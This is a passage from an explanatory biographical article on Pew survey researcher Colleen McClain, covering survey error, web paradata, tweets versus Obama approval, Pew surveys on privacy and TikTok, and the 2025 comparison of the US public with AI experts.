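# Colleen McClain: survey methodologist and technology researcher at Pew Research Center

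## Training and early research at the University of Michigan

Colleen McClain is a senior researcher at Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan organization in Washington, D.C., that polls the American public on politics, religion, science and technology. She specializes in the internet and technology, including parents, children and their devices, artificial intelligence, social media and privacy. She trained in survey methodology at the University of Michigan. In two *Social Science Computer Review* articles from her Michigan years, she and her co-authors examined the records people leave behind while filling in a web survey, and whether tweets about Barack Obama could stand in for polls of his approval.

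McClain was a PhD candidate in the University of Michigan's Program in Survey Methodology, according to her author biography in Pasek, McClain and colleagues' *Who's Tweeting About the President?*, published online in 2019 and in print in 2020. She has an MS in the subject from Michigan, according to *Colleen McClain*, a later speaker profile from the Family Online Safety Institute. Neither biography indicates whether she completed the doctorate. The program's name has since changed to include "Survey and Data Science", according to a biography of her co-author Brady West at the bookseller Libris.

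### Survey methodology and total survey error

Survey methodology draws on several disciplines to study how researchers design, carry out and analyze surveys, and how surveys go wrong. Jans, Meyers and Fricker (2015) argued in *Social Science Survey Methodology Training* that students need core statistical and survey skills whichever social science they come from.

Suppose a town clerk wants to know how many of the town's 10,000 adults use its library. The clerk draws 1,000 names at random from a list of those adults and sends each person a questionnaire. This is a probability sample because everyone on the list has a known, nonzero chance of selection, here one in ten. A poll on the library's website would not qualify, because nobody knows how likely a given resident is to see it.

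Weighting counts some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population on known traits. For example, 500 people in a town reply to a survey, 100 of them under 30 and 400 older. Sixty of the younger people and 120 of the older ones use the library, or 36% of all respondents. But people under 30 are 30% of the town and only 20% of the replies. Counting each younger reply as 1.5 and each older reply as 0.875 raises the estimate to 39%.

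The margin of error around that figure is roughly 4 percentage points, and it accounts only for chance in drawing the sample. Total survey error is a framework that covers all the ways an estimate can differ from the truth. Hu (2016), in *Paradata and Other Auxiliary Data*, a chapter of a University of Michigan guide, uses four kinds of error. The clerk's list may omit people who moved in last month (coverage error). Another draw of 1,000 names would give a slightly different answer (sampling error). People who love the library may be more likely to return the form (nonresponse error). Two neighbors who borrow only e-books may answer differently, one ticking "yes" and the other "no" (measurement error), and weighting by age would not correct this.

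Nonresponse is the error that people outside the field most often misjudge, because they look only at the response rate. As Hu explains, the bias depends on that rate and also on how far the people who answered differ from the people who did not:

bias = (1 − response rate) × (average among respondents − average among nonrespondents)

If 39% of those who replied use the library but only 29% of those who didn't reply do, the bias is half of the 10-point difference, or 5 points, which is more than the margin of error. If both groups use the library at the same rate, the bias is zero however few people reply.

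The same arithmetic applies to professional polls. In January 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed members of its American Trends Panel, a standing panel of randomly recruited US adults. Of 9,302 people sampled, 8,512 responded, a rate of 92%. The cumulative response rate, which also accounts for people who had declined to join the panel or had dropped out of it, was 3%. The margin of sampling error was plus or minus 1.4 points. The textbook formula for a simple random sample of that size gives about 1.1, and the margin was larger mostly because Pew oversampled some groups and then weighted them back down. At a 3% response rate, nearly all of any difference between participants and everyone else becomes error in the estimate unless weighting removes it, and the margin of sampling error does not include this error.

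### Web survey paradata

*A typology of web survey paradata for assessing total survey error* (McClain, Couper and colleagues, 2019) reviewed what was known about the online collection of paradata, which are data about the process of answering a survey. Researchers usually know very little about people who don't respond to a survey. Paradata can fill part of that gap because some exist even for people who never reached the first question. McClain is the first of the paper's seven authors. The second, Mick Couper, introduced the word "paradata" to the field.

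In this review with case studies, McClain and colleagues argued that earlier work on web paradata had concentrated on measurement error, for instance by timing how long people spent on a question, and had neglected other kinds of error. They therefore sorted paradata by the survey stage that produces them and asked which errors a researcher could investigate at each stage.

Kunz and Hadler (2020) summarized the typology in *Web Paradata in Survey Research*, a guide for survey practitioners. The four phases in the table below come from McClain and her co-authors. The examples come from Kunz and Hadler, as do the errors for the prior-survey and access phases.

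| Phase | Examples of paradata | Errors they can help reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Prior survey | Device, speed and skipped questions in earlier rounds; history of taking part | Nonresponse, when people leave a panel; measurement, when they switch devices |
| Recruitment | Time of each invitation; whether an email bounced; whether the person opened it | Coverage and nonresponse |
| Access | Time of first login; number of login attempts; type of device and browser | Nonresponse; measurement, where the device affects the answers |
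| Response | Time per question; changed answers; mouse movements; last page before quitting | Mostly measurement |

Suppose the town puts its library questionnaire online. Bounced emails would point to bad addresses, which rewording the questions won't fix. If people open the invitation and go no further, the clerk has a nonresponse problem, and can compare early with late respondents to get some idea of who is missing. If several people quit at the same page, that suggests a problem with the page. Other paradata are useful while the person is still answering. Someone who picks the same option for twenty rating questions in a few seconds is probably not reading them, and the software can ask that person to slow down.

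It is easy to read too much into these records. A long pause may come from a confusing question, careful thought or a ringing phone, and Kunz and Hadler warn that such data are seldom easy to interpret without a theory of what the respondent is doing. Collecting the most detailed data requires a script that runs on the respondent's device, and the data are lost if the browser blocks it. Recruitment paradata also tend to be most limited for nonrespondents, where they would be most useful. A web survey with a probability sample usually starts from postal addresses, so researchers know little about people who ignore the letter beyond the date it was mailed.

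McClain and colleagues expected researchers to keep debating what counts as paradata, including whether the term covers motion data that a phone collects in the background or administrative records that a researcher links to survey answers.

### Tweets and presidential approval

Digital trace data are records, such as posts, that people leave when they use online services, rather than answers they give to a researcher. They are cheap to collect and plentiful, and in the 2010s some researchers hoped that they might replace surveys for certain purposes. Several studies were based on the idea that the tone of tweets about a president should follow the president's approval rating. Josh Pasek and McClain, both at Michigan, tested that idea more stringently with Frank Newport and Stephanie Marken of the polling company Gallup, which supplied the survey data.

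They saw two ways in which tweets might match a poll. Tweets could be a collection of individual opinions, in which case it matters a great deal who is tweeting. Or they could reflect what society as a whole is paying attention to, in which case an unrepresentative set of users might matter little. To find out who is tweeting, researchers often guess each user's age, sex or politics from the account, but these guesses add errors. McClain had already worked on this problem, and in 2018 presented a conference paper with three colleagues on how well such methods perform. The Twitter study avoided these guesses by using the known demographics of Gallup's respondents to look for the groups whose approval of Obama rose and fell with the tweets.

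The 120 million tweets, all containing the word "Obama" and posted from January 2009 to September 2014, came from Topsy, a now-defunct data vendor that Apple bought in 2013. The polling came from Gallup's daily survey of about 500 people. The two sources had 1,960 days in common. The article reports 286,630 usable approval answers, of which 53.8% were favorable. That total is hard to reconcile with a footnote that puts the daily average at 480, which would make about 940,000 answers over the 1,960 days. The percentages in the article's tables also imply the larger number. The discrepancy probably matters little for the smoothed trends on which the main argument is based.

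To score the tweets, the team treated each day's posts as one long document and counted words with a sentiment dictionary, a list that labels words as positive or negative. The dictionary also catches negation, so that "not good" does not count in the president's favor:

sentiment = ((positive − negated positive) − (negative − negated negative)) ÷ total words

The collection's 2.9 billion words included about 70 million positive words, 89 million negative words, 787,000 negated positives and 473,000 negated negatives. The formula gives these counts a score of about −0.007, or seven more negative than positive words per thousand. Daily scores ranged from −0.034 to 0.083, with the highest when Obama received the Nobel Peace Prize. One of the lowest came in April 2013, when hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and reported that explosions had injured Obama.

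Daily approval was the share who approved among those who gave an opinion. The team did not weight the Gallup answers, reasoning that Twitter users were no more likely to resemble the nation than to resemble Gallup's respondents. They put approval and sentiment on a common scale and smoothed both to remove day-to-day noise. The correlation between the two series was .67 with smoothing and .44 without it.

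Next came the subgroups. Gallup's data allowed 44 simple groups, such as women or people with postgraduate education, and 828 combinations of two traits. The team modeled sentiment as a weighted sum of the groups' approval trends:

sentiment on a given day ≈ b₁ × approval in group 1 + b₂ × approval in group 2 + …, with every b zero or greater

The team tried an ordinary regression, which allows negative weights, and it fitted almost perfectly. But many of the weights were negative, which made no sense because a group cannot send fewer than zero tweets. When the team allowed only nonnegative weights, the weights for 39 of the 44 simple groups dropped to zero. People with postgraduate education had the largest remaining weight (.42), followed by people who lean Democratic (.16), Black respondents (.15), people without a high school diploma (.13) and people of other races (.03). The weights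 describe whose approval moved in step with the tone of Twitter, not each group's share of tweets.

The resulting mixture tracked the tweets better than overall approval did, and a mixture of two-trait groups did better still. The team then checked how much of each match came from the long decline that approval and sentiment shared.

| Approval series compared with Twitter sentiment | Whole period | After detrending | Average over one-year windows | One-year windows with a positive correlation |
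|---|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | .67 | .18 | .18 | 72% |
| Mixture of simple groups | .82 | .32 | .40 | 85% |
| Mixture of two-trait groups | .90 | .63 | .69 | 94% |

Two series correlate strongly when they rise above and fall below their own averages at the same times. More than 75% of Gallup's respondents approved of Obama when he took office, but he lost much of that approval over the following years. The tone of tweets also fell, from slightly positive to slightly negative. Both series were high at the beginning and low at the end, which is enough to produce a strong correlation whatever happened in between. Anything else that declined steadily from 2009 to 2014 would also have correlated with approval.

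To remove the trend the two series shared, the team subtracted a 132-day moving average from each and correlated what was left. If people who grew less approving of Obama in a given month also tweeted more harshly that month, the detrended series should still agree, but their correlation was only .18. Separately, the team computed the correlation within each of the 1,595 possible 365-day spans, where the long decline has less influence. The average was also .18, and in 28% of the spans approval and sentiment moved in opposite directions. Pasek, Newport, Marken and others had seen the same pattern in an earlier study of economic confidence and tweets about "jobs", which matched closely over eight years but erratically within any single year.

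A correlation of .18 means that the two series share about 3% of their variation. This comes close to ruling out the use people had in mind, which was tracking how opinion changes between polls.

The two-trait mixture passed both checks, and Pasek and colleagues saw some promise in it, but there are reasons to be more cautious than they were. The procedure could draw on 828 trends to match a single smooth curve, and the groups it chose are peculiar: Republicans without a high school diploma, people with advanced degrees and modest incomes, and unemployed people with household incomes of $120,000 or more. The team reran the model on 10,000 random resamplings of the days and mostly got the same leading groups, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because resampling days from a smoothed curve hardly changes its shape. The detrended and one-year checks also reused the six years of data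 to which the team had fitted the model. The researchers acknowledged that they had no test on fresh data and could not be sure they had avoided overfitting, which means mistaking chance patterns in one dataset for general ones.

They listed other limits. Gallup asks about the president's performance in office, while a tweet can be about anything, and daily sentiment responded even to Obama's birthday. The method can't detect a group that tweets in the same tone every day, because correlation registers only change. Strong partisans could have written most of the tweets without getting any weight in the model. Another social network might have given different results. The researchers concluded that learning whether tweets express their writers' opinions would require surveying people and reading the same people's posts.

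### AI-simulated respondents

By 2026, some companies were asking AI models what the public thinks instead of surveying people, a practice known as "silicon sampling", according to a Q&A from Pew Research Center. McClain's colleagues at Pew tested the idea that year, but she is not among the study's six authors.

The researchers gave AI models profiles of people and had the models answer survey questions as those people's "digital twins". They compared the synthetic results with those of high-quality polls and checked how much the results depended on the choice of model. Smith and five co-authors reported in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) that the synthetic surveys estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. In a further chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026),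 the team found that the simulated respondents exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look almost universal.

Those two faults can have a common cause. Suppose 60% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats favor some policy, and a model gives every simulated person the typical answer for their party. Simulated support is then 100% among Republicans and zero among Democrats, so the gap between the parties grows from 20 points to 100, and all the disagreement within each party disappears. If the parties are the same size, the national figure is still correct, at 50%. A good match on the overall number is therefore poor evidence that the simulation works, much as a good match over six years was poor evidence for Twitter.

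Pew has a stake in the answer because its business is interviewing people. *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* (Deane, 2026), published two days before the results, restated Pew's policy that only real people answer its surveys. But others have reached similar conclusions. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) described a separate study in which digital twins failed to reproduce the views of the people they were modeled on. Courtney Kennedy, Pew's vice president of methods and innovation, acknowledged in the Pew Research Center Q&A that AI may eventually imitate people's answers more accurately. She would still object, because she thinks the point of a poll is to ask real people for their views.

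## Pew surveys on the pandemic, social media and privacy, 2020 to 2024

At Pew, McClain moved from studying survey errors to running surveys. McClain, Faverio and colleagues (2023) note in *How Americans View Data Privacy* that the center is a subsidiary of The Pew Charitable Trusts, its primary funder, and takes no policy positions. Its researchers can report that most Americans want stricter privacy rules without the center endorsing them. The percentages in McClain's reports measure the public's views and don't indicate her own.

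### How the American Trends Panel works

Most of the surveys in this section used the American Trends Panel, which has roughly 10,000 members and does not accept volunteers. Since 2018 Pew has mailed invitations to a random sample of home addresses, and the adult with the next birthday in each household takes a first survey and may then join, according to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel*. Pew recruited the earliest members, from 2014 to 2017, by calling random phone numbers.

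Many surveys go to only about half the panel, which saves money and spares people from constant questionnaires. About 60 fast responders get each survey first, so researchers can catch mistakes before everyone else sees them. They later remove anyone who left very many questions blank or always picked the first or last answer. They removed five people from the 2023 privacy survey.

Interviewing the same people repeatedly may change them, for example by making them think more about privacy. Survey researchers call this panel conditioning. Pew says most studies, including one of its own, have found no serious damage to the data.

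The panel's cumulative response rate of about 3% is the product of four numbers, which Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2024) gives for a survey in the summer of that year. Only 11% of the people Pew approached answered a recruitment survey. Of those it then invited to join the panel, 73% agreed, 40% of the people who agreed were still active, and 87% of the active members answered this survey:

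0.11 × 0.73 × 0.40 × 0.87 ≈ 0.03, or 3%

Pew weights the results by traits such as age, education, race, party, religion and whether people volunteer. It probably includes volunteering because people who agree to take surveys for years are more public-spirited than average.

### Positions and co-authors

Pew's staff page for McClain does not give the date she joined. She probably joined around late 2020, because she is not credited in internet reports that Pew published in April and August 2020, and the oldest items listed on an earlier copy of her staff page include work on COVID-19 contact tracing. This is a guess, since the credits list only the people who worked on each report.

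She was a research associate in 2021, and Pew still credited her as one in an April 2024 report. By April 2025, when Pew published its report comparing the public with AI experts, her staff page listed her as a senior researcher.

Pew's acknowledgments list the "primary researchers", who led the work, separately from a wider "research team", and also list editors, designers and survey methodologists. The privacy report's four primary researchers are also its four authors. In the April 2024 credits, Monica Anderson is the only primary researcher and McClain is one of six people on the research team, so McClain's name in the acknowledgments does not always mean she led the study.

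Four reports show how often the same people recur. The authors come from Pew's acknowledgments, the privacy report and a bibliography, ICTlogy's *McClain, Colleen*.

| Report | Authors, in order |
|---|---|
| *The Internet and the Pandemic* (2021) | McClain, Emily Vogels, Andrew Perrin, Stella Sechopoulos, Lee Rainie |
| *The State of Gig Work in 2021* | Monica Anderson, McClain, Michelle Faverio, Risa Gelles-Watnick |
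| *How Americans View Data Privacy* (2023) | McClain, Faverio, Anderson, Eugenie Park |
| *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) | McClain, Anderson, Olivia Sidoti, A. Bishop |

Anderson is the director of internet and technology research, a post that Rainie held before her. McClain and Gelles-Watnick were the only primary researchers on another Pew report. Jeffrey Gottfried, an associate director, was on the research team for the privacy report, and McClain was on the team for a report that he led.

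### The pandemic and social media

Contact tracing means finding people who may have caught a disease from a known case and asking them, often by phone, to isolate. Majorities of US adults told Pew they would be open to some parts of the process, while others were reluctant to engage fully with health authorities. McClain also reported that eight in ten Americans don't generally answer cellphone calls from unknown numbers, which may prevent tracers from reaching even people who are willing to help.

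The survey probably overstates willingness for another reason. Everyone in the sample had already agreed to answer questions from an organization that contacted them unexpectedly, and such people may be more willing than average to talk to a health department.

For *The Internet and the Pandemic*, McClain and her co-authors asked adults how much they had relied on the internet. Ninety percent called it essential or important to them personally, according to a summary by the Benton Institute, a broadband policy organization. Fifty-eight percent called it essential, up from 53% in April 2020, and 40% had used technology in new ways.

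During the pandemic, 15% of people with home broadband had trouble paying for it. The share was 34% among those with household incomes under $30,000 and 8% among those with incomes between $50,000 and $74,999. The overall figure leaves out people who had no home broadband, some of them because of the price, so it understates how many people found the cost a problem.

The panel was entirely online in those years. Pew gave a tablet and a data plan to members who had no internet at home. People who accept a tablet may value the internet more than people who turn one down, which could have pushed the 90% up a little. Since mid-2024, new members have been able to choose phone interviews instead. In a later survey, 72% of adults said the pandemic had done more to drive the country apart than to bring it together.

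McClain's social media work from the same period covered whether platforms should ban Donald Trump, what people think "cancel culture" means, and who posts about politics. Only 9% of adult social media users said they often post or share things about political or social issues. A small minority may therefore write most of the political posts on a platform, which would help explain the trouble she and Josh Pasek had at Michigan with tweets about Obama.

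### Data privacy and AI

The privacy survey of 5,101 adults ran from May 15 to 21, 2023, and had a margin of error of plus or minus 1.7 points. Pew had asked several of the same questions in 2019, so McClain and her co-authors could look for changes.

A Pew survey found that 81% of adults were very or somewhat concerned about how companies use the data they collect, and 71% about how the government uses it. Concern about the government was up from 64% in 2019, and the whole increase came from Republicans, who went from 63% to 77% while Democrats barely changed (66% to 65%). The share who said they understood little or nothing about what companies do with their data rose from 59% to 67%. More regulation of what companies can do with customers' information had the support of 78% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans.

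People's behavior looked less cautious. Fifty-six percent said they frequently agree to privacy policies without reading them. The report highlights that 45% of Americans are concerned about companies' use of their data and yet frequently skip the policies, which sounds like a contradiction in people's attitudes. But 45% is what one would expect if the two had nothing to do with each other:

0.81 × 0.56 ≈ 0.45

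Of the people most concerned about privacy, 52% frequently skipped privacy policies, compared with 58% of the least concerned. The difference by knowledge was much larger, with 75% of the people who knew most about privacy and cybersecurity frequently skipping the policies, compared with 36% of those who knew least. McClain and her co-authors pointed out that they had not designed the survey to find out why. One possible reason is that 61% of adults considered the policies ineffective at explaining how companies use data.

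The team also ran a small wording experiment. They asked half the respondents whether certain police methods, such as breaking the passcode on someone's phone, were acceptable in a criminal investigation. They asked the other half the same questions but added that public safety was at risk. The answers differed only modestly, which is some evidence that the results did not depend on that detail.

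Several questions concerned AI, only half a year after the release of ChatGPT. Among people who had heard of AI:

- 70% had little or no trust in companies to use it responsibly in their products;
- 81% expected companies to use AI to handle personal information in ways that people would not be comfortable with;
- 62% expected companies to use it in ways that could make people's lives easier.

Many people evidently expected both uncomfortable and helpful uses of AI. College graduates were more likely than people with a high school diploma or less to expect uncomfortable uses (87% against 74%) and helpful ones (74% against 52%). A single scale from optimism to pessimism about AI would not have shown this pattern.

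Of all respondents, 55% said it was unacceptable to use computer programs to decide who is eligible for public assistance, and 28% said it was acceptable. The report presents this as a finding about AI, but "computer programs" could also cover a simple income calculator. Respondents were almost evenly divided on smart speakers that learn to recognize voices, with 44% against and 42% in favor.

### Support for a TikTok ban

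The video app TikTok belonged to the Chinese company ByteDance, and US politicians argued that this put Americans' data and national security at risk. Pew asked adults several times whether they supported or opposed a government ban. The figures below come from Pew Research Center's *By more than two-to-one, Americans support U.S. government banning TikTok* (2023), *A declining share of adults, and few teens* and *Support for a U.S. TikTok ban continues to decline*. The 2025 figures come from reposts and news coverage by Media Confidential and Net Influencer.

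| % who support a ban | All adults | Republicans | Democrats | TikTok users | Nonusers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 50 | 60 | 43 | 19 | 60 |
| September–October 2023 | 38 | 50 | 29 | 16 | 47 |
| July–August 2024 | 32 | 42 | 24 | 10 | 42 |
| Early 2025 | 34 | 39 | 30 | 12 | 45 |

Could the fall from 38% to 32% be an accident of who happened to be in each sample? The margin of error answers that question. At the usual 95% level of confidence it is

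margin = 1.96 × √(deff × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here *n* is the number of respondents and *p* is the share giving a particular answer, which pollsters usually set at 0.5 because that gives the widest margin. The design effect, *deff*, measures how much precision a survey loses through its sample design and weighting. It equals 1 for a simple random sample and rises when a few people's answers count much more than everyone else's, because the estimate then depends heavily on those few.

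Pew surveyed 8,842 adults in fall 2023. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of 1.04 points, but Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2023) reports 1.6. The design effect is the square of the ratio between them, (1.6 ÷ 1.04)², or about 2.4, so the survey was about as precise as a simple random sample of 3,700 people. The Argument's *How our surveys work* gives 2.0 as a rough ceiling that many practitioners aim for unless they deliberately oversample some groups. Pew oversampled Hispanic men, Black men and Asian adults in this survey.

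In summer 2024 Pew surveyed 10,658 adults with a margin of 1.2 points, a figure it had to correct in the published results that October. The same calculation gives a design effect of about 1.6. To compare two independent surveys, one combines their margins:

margin on the difference = √(1.6² + 1.2²) = 2.0 points

The fall was 6 points, three times that margin. Before rounding, it could have been as small as 5 points, which is still far outside the margin. The formula also assumes that different people took each survey, but many panel members probably took both. That overlap usually makes a change easier to detect, because people tend to give similar answers each time.

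Other explanations also account for little of the fall in support. Pew changed its survey contractor between the two surveys and began interviewing some people by phone, but only 396 of the 10,658 respondents answered that way. Even if none of them had supported a ban, support among the online respondents would have been about 33% before weighting. Adult use of TikTok rose only from 31% to 32%, which would have lowered support by about 0.3 points if users' and nonusers' views had stayed the same. Support fell in both groups.

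The earlier fall, from 50% to 38%, is also far larger than sampling error, but it is harder to interpret. The margin of error, which Courtney Kennedy, then Pew's director of survey research, called a "fatally flawed metric" in Undark's *In Fallout Over Polls, ‘Margin of Error’ Gets New Scrutiny* (2020), does not account for the effects of question order or news events. The March 2023 question was part of a foreign policy study that is not listed among the publications on McClain's staff page. Respondents first said where they thought TikTok's parent company was based, then answered 14 questions about foreign policy and the US image before giving their view on a ban. TikTok's chief executive testified before Congress that same week. Both the earlier questions and the news could have made people think of China and temporarily raised support for a ban. If either did, the effect was not uniform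 across age groups. Support among adults under 30 was 29% in both surveys, while among people 65 and older it fell from 71% to 49%.

As support for a TikTok ban fell between March 2023 and summer 2024, the share who were unsure rose from 28% to 39% and opposition rose from 22% to 28%. A ban also became a real possibility in April 2024, when President Biden signed a law requiring ByteDance to sell the app or face a ban.

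Support for a TikTok ban rose slightly to 34% in early 2025, a change about as large as chance alone could produce. The gap between the parties narrowed as Republican support slipped to 39% and Democratic support rose to 30%. For the first time, Pew also asked people why they held their views. Most supporters named data security and Chinese ownership as major reasons, while most opponents thought a ban would threaten free speech. The share who saw TikTok as a national security threat had fallen from 59% in 2023 to 49%.

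TikTok later made a deal that put its US operations largely in the hands of non-Chinese investors. By then 37% of adults used the app, up from 21% in 2021, according to *TikTok use grows as ban support falls* (2026), a local news report on Pew's data.

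## The 2025 comparison of the US public with AI experts

In April 2025 Pew published *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), its first side-by-side comparison of the two groups' views. The report drew on surveys of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 experts, and on 30 interviews with experts. The experts were far more optimistic than the public about AI's effect on the country, on work and on their own lives. But majorities of both groups wanted more control over AI in their lives, and majorities of both worried more about too little government regulation than too much.

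Pew lists five primary researchers: McClain, Brian Kennedy, Jeffrey Gottfried, Monica Anderson and Giancarlo Pasquini. It named McClain and Kennedy as the contacts for journalists. Kennedy explained in Pew Research Center's Q&A *Why and how we compared the public's views of artificial intelligence* that Pew had been studying public attitudes to AI since 2021 and wanted to know where people who work on the technology agree and disagree with the public. Anderson added, in a Brookings Institution podcast with Nicol Turner Lee, that few studies had asked people in the field for their views (Turner Lee and Anderson, 2025, *What experts and the public think about AI*). Turner Lee said on the podcast that she was one of three outside advisers to the project.

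### Finding the experts

Nobody keeps a list of AI experts in the United States, so Pew could not draw a probability sample of them. The team defined experts as people living in the US whose work or research in AI or a related field shows expertise, and looked for them among the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences held in 2023 and 2024. These ranged from NeurIPS, a large machine learning research conference, to trade shows and meetings on ethics, government, finance and health care. Kennedy and his colleagues expected women and Black and Hispanic researchers to be scarce, so they included NeurIPS affinity groups such as Black in AI and Women in ML.

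The researchers took names from conference proceedings and speaker lists and removed people who appeared to live abroad, checking LinkedIn profiles and personal websites when they were unsure. This left 8,377 people, and the sample included all 7,933 whose email addresses the researchers found.

Pew invited 600 people in mid-August 2024, but very few completed the survey. It then waited until the fall term had begun, when academics might be easier to reach, and rewrote the invitation to be more appealing and to stress the topic. In September it offered a random half of another 400 people a $25 gift card for finishing the survey, and based on the results, it made the same offer in the full launch on October 3. The survey closed on October 31 after three reminders. Pew used two screening questions to exclude 29 people who did not confirm that they lived in the US and that their work related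 to AI.

Of the rest, 1,013 finished the survey, 41 refused or quit partway, 6,850 never logged on, and 444 had no email address that Pew could find:

response rate = 1,013 ÷ (1,013 + 41 + 6,850 + 444) ≈ 12%

The public survey ran on the American Trends Panel from August 12 to 18, 2024, with the panel's usual weighting and a margin of error of plus or minus 1.6 points. Pew did not weight the expert survey because no reliable figures exist on the makeup of the field.

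Pew gives the expert survey a margin of error of 3.1 points, the standard figure for a simple random sample of 1,013. But the team emailed everyone whose address it had rather than drawing a random sample. The margin is therefore at best a rough guide to how much the percentages might vary if chance had determined who replied.

### What the interviews added

At the end of the expert survey, 57% of respondents said they were willing to be interviewed. Pew chose 30 of them, with roughly equal numbers of men and women and of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian experts. Each spoke over Zoom for about half an hour, usually with an interviewer of the same race or ethnicity. The interviews covered bias, regulation, who designs AI and its effects on society.

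Only 2% of the experts surveyed, about 20 people, were Black, which was too few for Pew to report their answers separately. The interviews, which included seven Black experts, partly made up for this. One of them described asking an AI tool for an image of a Black family around a table and getting several pictures in which everyone was biracial. An expert at a university doubted that members of Congress understood AI well enough to regulate it. Another at a nonprofit wanted limited rules so that the country could compete, but thought that having no guardrails would be "wild". The interviews help explain the survey answers but cannot show how common any view is, and Pew warns that they do not represent any group.

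### Where the experts and the public differ

| Question | Answer | Public (%) | Experts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the US over the next 20 years | Positive | 17 | 56 |
| | Equally positive and negative | 33 | 23 |
| | Negative | 35 | 15 |
| | Not sure | 16 | 6 |
| Increased use of AI in daily life | More excited than concerned | 11 | 47 |
| | More concerned than excited | 51 | 15 |
| | Equally concerned and excited | 38 | 38 |
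| AI's effect on them personally | More likely to benefit them | 24 | 76 |
| | More likely to harm them | 43 | 15 |
| | Not sure | 33 | 9 |
| Number of US jobs over the next 20 years | Fewer | 64 | 39 |
| | More | 5 | 19 |
| | Not much difference | 14 | 33 |
| | Not sure | 16 | 10 |
| Control over AI in their own lives | Want more | 55 | 57 |
| | Comfortable with what they have | 19 | 38 |
| | Not sure | 26 | 4 |
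| Bigger worry about US regulation of AI | Will not go far enough | 58 | 56 |
| | Will go too far | 21 | 28 |
| | Not sure | 21 | 16 |

The widest gaps concerned work. Seventy-four percent of experts thought it extremely or very likely that AI would make people more productive over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Experts were also more likely than the public to expect a positive effect on how people do their jobs (73% to 23%) and on the economy (69% to 21%). The public was most hopeful about medical care, which 44% expected AI to improve, compared with 84% of experts.

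The experts also expected job losses in some occupations. In both groups, 73% expected fewer jobs for cashiers, and the shares were also close for journalists and software engineers. The public was more likely than the experts to expect fewer jobs for teachers (43% against 31%) and doctors (28% against 18%). But 62% of experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public, likely because the two groups disagreed about what AI could already do. Among experts, 51% thought AI would do better than professional drivers at taking someone from one place to another, compared with 19% of the public.

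The public was also more inclined than experts to expect AI to think on its own. Forty percent of adults thought this was extremely or very likely within 20 years, while 48% of experts called it unlikely. Thirty-five percent of adults thought it extremely or very likely that AI would cause major harm to humans, compared with 20% of experts.

### Where they agree

Only 9% of the public and 11% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on elections. Experts were more likely than the public to expect a negative effect (61% against 50%). Both groups were nearly as skeptical about AI's effect on the news. In each group, 55% were extremely or very concerned about bias in AI's decisions, and about two-thirds or more said the same about people getting inaccurate information from AI. Few in either group thought AI was likely to make humans happier.

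Most people in both groups also doubted that the government would regulate AI well, with 62% of adults and 53% of experts expressing little or no confidence. The shares who felt the same way about companies developing and using AI responsibly were 59% and 55%. Anderson told Turner Lee that the agreement on personal control was one of the findings that stood out to her. In her view, experts are subject to the technology just as other people are.

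The public and the experts differ more on personal control when "not sure" answers are excluded. A quarter of the public was unsure, but hardly any of the experts were. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's science and society research and worked on the study, told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, that someone who answers "not sure" is a bit like an undecided voter. Among people who took a side, 74% of the public (55 ÷ 74) and 60% of experts (57 ÷ 95) wanted more control. On regulation, the same calculation gives 73% and 67%, so the two groups still mostly agree.

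The regulation question has a different weakness, which is that it had no option for people who expected the government to get it about right. It asked whether people were more concerned that the government would go too far or not far enough, and the only other option was "not sure". The answers show which worry is more common, but not how many people are seriously worried. The report's chapter on regulation also reverses the "not sure" figures, giving 21% for experts and 16% for the public. The table above uses the figures from the full results at the end of the report.

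Among the public, 64% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans worried more about too little regulation of AI than too much. Seventy percent of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI well. Joe Biden was still president when Pew asked, which may explain some of the gap in confidence.

### Differences among the experts

Sixty-three percent of the men in the expert survey expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the women. The men were also more likely to feel more excitement than concern about AI (53% vs. 30%) and to think they would one day trust it to make important decisions for them (58% vs. 30%). The women were more likely to want greater control over AI in their lives (67% vs. 54%). Half of the men thought AI designers take women's experiences and views into account at least somewhat well, compared with 27% of the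 women.

About 210 women answered, so a 27-point gap is much too large to be due to chance alone. McClain and her co-authors describe the gender differences as wider among experts than among the public, where 22% of men and 12% of women expected a positive effect. That is correct in percentage points, but the relative difference is similar, since men in both groups were about 1.8 times as likely as women to expect a positive effect.

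Some of the gender gap among experts could reflect differences in their work, for instance if women in the sample were more likely to study AI ethics and people who study ethics are warier of AI. The published results cover gender, age and employer separately and don't show whether this is the case.

Experts' views differed most by employer on whether they trusted companies with AI. Sixty percent of experts at colleges and universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. University experts were also somewhat less likely to expect AI to have a positive effect on the country (55% against 63%) and more likely to want greater control over AI in their own lives (61% against 50%).

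### How far the comparison holds

"AI experts" is a generous name for the people in the sample. Sixty-six percent worked at a college or university, 21% at a private company and only 2% in government. Forty percent were students, and 18% had spent less than five years on AI. A graduate student with one conference paper could qualify, but an engineer who builds AI systems and never publishes or gives talks could not. Most of the names probably came from research conferences, since papers often have several authors and proceedings typically list their email addresses.

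When asked in the Pew Research Center Q&A whether the results represent all AI experts, Kennedy said no, because Pew cannot be certain that it reached every part of the field in the right proportion. McClain and her co-authors repeat the warning in the notes to their charts and often write "experts surveyed", though the report's title refers simply to "AI Experts".

A second possible objection is that the gap has more to do with who the experts are than with what they know. Half of them were Asian, 74% were men and 86% had postgraduate education. Asian adults were also the most optimistic racial or ethnic group in the public survey, with 31% expecting a positive effect on the country, although that estimate covers only English speakers. The corresponding figures were 15% for White adults, 19% for Hispanic adults and 15% for Black adults. If the public had the same racial and ethnic mix as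 the experts, the overall share would be

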